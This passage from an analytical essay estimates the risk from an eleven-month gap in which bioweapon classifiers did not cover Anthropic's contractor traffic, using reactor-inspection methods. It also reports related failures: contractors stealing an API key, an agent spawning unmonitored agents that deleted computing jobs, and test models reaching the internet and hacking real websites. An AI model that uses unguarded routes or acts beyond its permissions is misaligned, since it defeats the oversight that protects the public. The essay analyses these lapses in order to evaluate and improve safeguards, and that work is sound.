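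The ratio has errors too, because the overseer still has to measure the terms that remain. If it knows each lapse's Δp only to within a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. The true value could then be anywhere from 0.9 to 6.4, so the overseer couldn't be sure that the original lapse was worse, though it could be if the estimated ratio were 20. Using the same red team for both lapses would help, because testers who are half as good as real attackers will probably underestimate Δp for both. The comparison is less reliable if the lapses are far apart in time, since the number of attackers may have changed and a newer model may enable a worse attack.

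#### Different routes to harm

The ratio is not valid when the lapses concern different kinds of harm. Suppose the original lapse concerned biological attacks, and another concerned a cybercrime that people attempt 1,000 times a year. For 30 days, the second lapse raised the chance of success by 2 percentage points in a fifth of attempts, which adds about 0.33 expected crimes. Suppose also that one biological attack does as much harm as 1,000 of these crimes.

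If people attempt one biological attack a year, the biological lapse did as much expected harm as 0.066 crimes, so it was a fifth as serious as the cyber lapse. If they attempt 100 a year, it was 20 times as serious as the cyber lapse. So the overseer can't tell which lapse to deal with first, even with perfect data on cybercrime. Any doubt about how to compare deaths with stolen money would widen the range.

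#### Fixed limits

A ratio also can't show whether a lapse exceeded a fixed limit. The NRC can set its lowest boundary at 1 in a million because it has a number to compare with that boundary.

An AI overseer with a fixed limit could still work backwards from it to a break-even rate of attempts. Suppose the limit is 0.001 expected successes per lapse. The original lapse adds 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ expected successes for each attempt per year, so it exceeds the limit if there are more than about 15 attempts a year. The overseer then needs only enough evidence to tell whether the actual rate is above or below 15. For some lapses, the break-even rate would be so high or so low that nobody would seriously dispute which side of it the actual rate is on.

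### The data that would narrow the range most

Some measurements would help much more than others. When an estimate multiplies several uncertain terms whose errors are independent, their uncertainties combine roughly as follows:

log F = √[(log f₁)² + (log f₂)² + (log f₃)²]

Each f is the factor by which one term could be wrong in either direction, and F is the factor for the result. Suppose the overseer knows the attempt rate to within a factor of 10, the rise in success to within a factor of 3, and the share of attempts reached to within a factor of 2. These figures are invented, but they show where new data would make a difference:

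| What the overseer then learns | Uncertainty in the result |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | Factor of 14 |
| The exact share of attempts reached | Factor of 13 |
| The exact rise in success | Factor of 11 |
| The attempt rate to within a factor of 3 | Factor of 5 |

Better estimating the most uncertain term helps more than measuring either of the others perfectly. If the goal is to estimate expected deaths instead of expected successes, the harm per success might be as uncertain as the attempt rate, and equally worth studying.

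The most valuable data would therefore be a shared count of serious attempts, with each developer using the same definition and grouping accounts that belong to the same people. Even a small count would narrow the estimate. If developers together confirmed nine attempts on one route in a year, and had missed none, the underlying rate would probably be between 4 and 17 a year, roughly a fourfold range compared with the hundredfold range in the example.

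Developers will miss some attempts, so they would also need to estimate how many. They could have testers pose as attackers without telling the staff who look for misuse. If the staff caught 30 out of 50 testers, they would be finding about 60% of attempts, and nine confirmed attempts would suggest a true number of about 15. Real attackers may hide better than testers, so the corrected figure could still be too low.

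The next priority would be regular, dated tests of safeguards that appear to be working. These would show how well the "intact" safeguards worked and give an overseer a recent baseline when one later failed.

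## A real case: contractor traffic without bioweapon classifiers, 2025 to 2026

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with the contractors who help train those models. Anthropic missed the gap during that time, though a regular test of every route into its models would have shown it. The company disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), the second of its regular assessments of catastrophic risk.

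The contractors provide human feedback. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released that September, they choose between a model's answers, evaluate its safety and test it by acting as adversaries. The Next Web reports that most of the 50,000 or so people with this access could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate fixed answers. Between them they had about 133 million exchanges with the models.

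### How the gap arose

The contractors' traffic ran with a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The setting turned off the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so suspicious conversations never reached a reviewer. Nobody could find them later without going back to the raw transcripts.

The classifiers had never worked on this route, so the gap opened when Anthropic first deployed models with them. This makes its start easier to date than that of most lapses. In the month of that deployment, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the new safeguards met the company's own standard.

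In February 2026, with the gap still open, Anthropic published its first assessment of this kind, also called *Risk Report* (2026). It listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the company's protections, and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". Yet the contractors were in effect exempt, and Anthropic had left their vetting to the vendors who employed them. According to the August report, as quoted by The Next Web, many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's two levels of chemical and biological danger, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic now thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and a red-teaming role would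 have been enough.

This case fits the definition of a finding well. The flag on the contractors' traffic degraded the safeguard, and the deficient performance was that nobody checked this route. Anthropic has acknowledged that its February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also failed to meet its own standard for exemptions. The fault was easy to foresee, and sending one obviously dangerous request through a contractor's account would have exposed it.

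Neither The Next Web's account nor *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), explains how Anthropic found the gap. In April 2026, the month the gap closed, an outside tip alerted the company to a different failure on the same platforms, but neither account connects the two discoveries. How Anthropic found this gap matters for judging how long others might last, because a routine check that caught it may also catch the next one, but a lucky discovery would give no reason to expect another.

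### What still protected the models

The flag turned off the classifiers, which are separate from the model, so the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests should still have worked. How much that training protected depends on which versions the contractors used. Developers use human feedback partly to improve a model's refusals, and an unfinished version may refuse less reliably than the public one. The flag didn't affect the protection of the model weights, and Anthropic still had transcripts it could review.

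Losing the alarms along with the blocking made the gap worse. As an invented example, suppose a classifier lets 5% of dangerous requests through and an attacker needs 100 answers. With the classifier working, the attacker has to send about 2,000 requests, and about 1,900 of them set off an alarm, so reviewers would have ample reason to close the account long before the attacker finishes. With the flag set, the attacker sends 100 requests and sets off no alarms. An analyst should therefore treat the flag as disabling two safeguards and rate the combined effect of losing both, as the NRC would.

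In the other failure on the platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to steal an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly, and used it on models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking their requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely that anyone used the key for biological weapons, and would worry more about someone collecting the model's answers to copy its abilities into another model. Still, the theft shows that some contractors were willing to misuse their access. An analyst would assess those two weeks separately because the model was more capable.

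### What the review covered

To look for misuse, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message the contractors had sent during the gap for harmful biological content. The Next Web gives the results, from which the third row follows by subtraction:

| Source of the transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | Not reported |
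| Contractors' other work | 62 | All |
| Contractors' red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although the content of a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this evidence. A red-teamer's job is to ask dangerous questions, so the role would be the best cover for someone who wanted the answers, and Anthropic singled it out as a way an attacker could gain access. If one of the 378 transcripts came from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 had a 92% chance of missing it. A few people could have read all of them in perhaps a week.

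Anthropic's second reason for reassurance is that most of the conversations were short, and it argues that serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated use over weeks. But a patient person could have asked for a little at a time. The average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges, or eight a day for eleven months, and the invented novice in the earlier example needed only 100 answers. To rule this out, a reviewer would need to group the transcripts by person and read them together. According to a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic similarly argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days because some misuse shows up only when staff look across many requests.

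Mowshowitz also doubts that an attacker would need sustained help. He argues that a would-be attacker may be stuck on a single problem, which one good answer could solve. This is plausible for someone with laboratory experience, but much less so for a novice, who would need help with nearly everything.

### Why finding nothing was expected

If the review would have recognised every case of misuse, finding none in 133 million exchanges allows us to be 95% confident that the underlying rate was below:

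3 / 133,000,000 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per exchange

That is about 1 in 44 million. If the review would have caught only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸.

The figure sounds more reassuring than it is, because exchanges are the wrong unit. A contractor who wanted a weapon might have had thousands of them, so the exchanges aren't independent tests of whether anyone was dangerous. Counting people gives a much looser limit:

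3 / 50,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁵ per person

The review therefore can't rule out a rate as high as 60 attackers per million people over the eleven months, or about 65 per million per year. In his model of bioterrorism, Righetti estimates that 0.01 to 0.3 people per million would try to cause an epidemic each year, depending on their training. The review's limit is more than 200 times his highest rate.

Applying his rates to the contractors gives the number of attempts to expect:

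50,000 × 0.01/1,000,000 × 11/12 = 0.0005

50,000 × 0.3/1,000,000 × 11/12 = 0.014

At the higher figure, the chance of no attempts is 98.6%. If the true rate were ten times that, the chance would still be 87%. Anthropic would have needed about 11 million contractors for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt at Righetti's highest rate.

With no attackers on the platforms, the review would have found nothing whether the classifiers stopped every dangerous request or none. Its result is therefore almost no evidence about whether the classifiers were useful. The 133 million exchanges aren't evidence that the classifiers are unnecessary or that Anthropic was lucky.

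Righetti's rates may not fit the contractors. His rates are for people who could already make a virus, and most contractors presumably couldn't. People without that ability might try less often because they expect to fail, or more often because they don't know how hard it is. Vetting should also have made attackers rarer among contractors than in the general population, but Anthropic's description of its vendors suggests that vetting made little difference. Attackers might also have taken the job for the access it gave, which would make them more common among contractors. Nobody outside the company is known to have been aware of the gap, but a contractor could have discovered it by asking the model about bioweapons.

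Anthropic has disrupted attempts to misuse Claude for biology, but these cases can't be used to estimate a rate for the formula, because asking a model for dangerous help falls far short of trying to start an epidemic.

### Filling in the formula

| Term | Value for this gap | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure time | About 11 months | Known to within a month |
| Share of attempts reached | All those made on the contractors' platforms | Known |
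| Attempts by contractors | 0.0005 to 0.014 over the whole gap | Guessed; at most about 3 if the review was reliable |
| Rise in the chance of success | 0.05 to 2.7 percentage points | Guessed, and probably too high |
| Harm per success | 2.5 million deaths on average | Guessed |

The limit of 3 attempts applies to the number an overseer should expect from such a group. If the review was perfect, the actual number was zero, but an overseer following the NRC would still rate the gap by what could have happened.

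The last two rows come from Righetti's model. For the rise in the chance of success, the calculation takes the increase in the share of people who could make a virus, and multiplies it by the share who wouldn't be stopped and by the 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. For science graduates this is 0.10 × 0.26 × 0.2, or 0.52 percentage points. The answer depends heavily on who the contractors were:

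| If all 50,000 contractors resembled | Expected attempts | Rise in chance of success | Expected extra epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 0.014 | 2.7 points | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Science and engineering graduates | 0.0014 | 0.52 points | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Everyone else | 0.0005 | 0.047 points | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The estimates range from about 1 in 5 million to 1 in 2,700, but the contractors must have been a mixture of the three groups. If 500 of them were biologists with PhDs and the rest were split equally between the other two groups, the gap added 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ expected epidemics, or about 1 chance in 140,000, equivalent to about 18 expected deaths. The biologists would be 1% of the contractors and account for half of the risk. Anthropic or its vendors could probably find out how many trained biologists had access, and that number would improve the estimate more than any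 further analysis of the 133 million exchanges.

These results are probably too high in one respect, because they count the whole difference between Righetti's baseline and his scenario with more capable AI as the classifiers' effect, even though the models still had their refusal training. In the Active Site laboratory trial, models without classifiers raised novices' success by only about 2 percentage points on the pooled estimate, compared with the 10 points Righetti assumes for graduates. Using 2.1 points instead would reduce the graduate row to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. However, the trial used models from the start of the gap, and Anthropic had a more capable one by February 2026, so a single figure for the whole eleven months can't be right.

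The attempt rate could move the result much further in the other direction. If just one contractor had been a graduate who seriously meant to cause an epidemic, the expected number of extra epidemics would have been 0.0052, or about 1 in 190, which is 700 times the estimate for the mixture. Nothing in the review suggests that there was such a person, but the estimate depends on the assumption that there almost certainly wasn't.

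### Added risk and lost confidence

The estimate above covers only the traffic Anthropic now knows about. Anthropic wrote that the gap in classifier coverage also suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in the assessment, thinks this is exactly the right thing to worry about.

The two effects need separate numbers. Suppose Anthropic has 20 routes into its models, and before April 2026 a careful analyst would have given each a 1% chance of a missing classifier that nobody had noticed. After finding one such gap, the analyst raises the chance to 5% for each of the other 19. The expected number of hidden gaps rises from 0.19 to 0.95. If every hidden gap were as dangerous as the contractors' one, the increase would be worth:

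0.76 × 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ = 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ expected epidemics over the next eleven months

All the numbers except the estimate for the gap itself are invented, but the comparison is still useful. The analyst's new doubts add about three quarters as much to the estimated risk as the gap that caused them. They could easily add more, because some routes have far more users than the contractors' platforms. Repairing the original gap doesn't remove these doubts.

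The extra 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ is a correction to an earlier estimate that was too low. The contractor gap didn't create this risk, because the other gaps, if they exist, were there before anyone found this one.

NRC analysts make a similar adjustment when paint jams one generator and they raise the probability that an identical, unpainted generator will fail. But the NRC includes the adjustment in the finding's rating, which mixes the damage done by the mistake with what it implies about similar equipment. That works tolerably well for two generators in the same building, but it would be confusing for an AI company, because the rating for one flag would depend mostly on guesses about other products. An overseer would do better to report the added risk, which would be used to rate the lapse, separately from the revised estimate for everything else, which would be used to decide what to inspect.

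The NRC's models also leave out causes shared between different kinds of equipment. Here the omission would matter a great deal, since other failures that Anthropic disclosed in August had different technical causes but look alike in how the company missed them:

- Filters that should have kept certain transcripts of AI deception out of the training data had the wrong settings for several generations of models, and nobody noticed.
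- Training systems repeatedly exposed the models' private reasoning to the process that rewards them, after staff believed they had removed almost every source of this error.
- Old instructions caused an employee's AI agent to start other agents without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs.

Mowshowitz also cites a failure in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered the failure only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

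All of these mistakes could have happened because Anthropic tended to assume a safeguard was running unless something went visibly wrong. If so, another hidden gap is more likely than an analyst would infer from the contractor flag alone. But Anthropic went looking for its own mistakes and published them, so the list can't be used to tell whether it makes more of them than its competitors do.

#### Checking the other routes

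Testing can restore confidence in an AI safeguard more easily than in a backup generator. A generator that starts today may still fail tomorrow, but a missing classifier never blocks a request, so one blocked request is strong evidence that a classifier is connected. Determining how well the classifier works still requires a red team.

The test would have to cover the alarms as well as the blocking. The absence of alarms on the contractors' platforms should have looked suspicious, but it looked the same as innocent traffic. When Anthropic finally reviewed the traffic, it flagged about 40 contractor transcripts for each month of the gap, mostly from red-teaming exercises, so a working classifier would almost certainly have raised some alarms every month. If Anthropic had tracked how many alarms each route normally produced, it might have noticed within weeks that this one produced none.

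### How Anthropic and its critics responded

Anthropic changed its rating for February 2026 from "very low" to "low". It also thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, so the new rating seems to reflect lost confidence more than added risk. Mowshowitz argues that if one "very low" rating was wrong when Anthropic published it, readers have less reason to believe the others.

Most of the press passed over the gap. The Next Web considered it the most serious thing in the document, but noted that most coverage led with the misalignment rating. Axios did so in a story that also covered a powerful model Anthropic had decided not to release. The security post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues that an eleven-month gap that "silenced its own logging" is not a minor incident, regardless of its consequences. That seems right about how well Anthropic was managing its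 safeguards, but it is harder to support as a judgement of how much danger the gap caused, since the estimate for a mixed group of contractors is around 1 in 140,000.

Mowshowitz was more troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many people they reach than by the mistake itself. He also suggested that people who claim to have got past Anthropic's classifiers may well have found a route with no classifier on it. If he is right, paying testers to find clever tricks would miss an important part of the problem.

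Mowshowitz and The Next Web both pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of these assessments but had not done so. An outside reviewer could, for instance, have read the other 348 red-teaming transcripts or checked how the company had tested its other routes. Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic still improved moderately, because the company had disclosed failures it could have kept private.

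Anthropic says it published the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards by the time the assessment came out. The rivals may have no such gaps, or they may not have looked for them.
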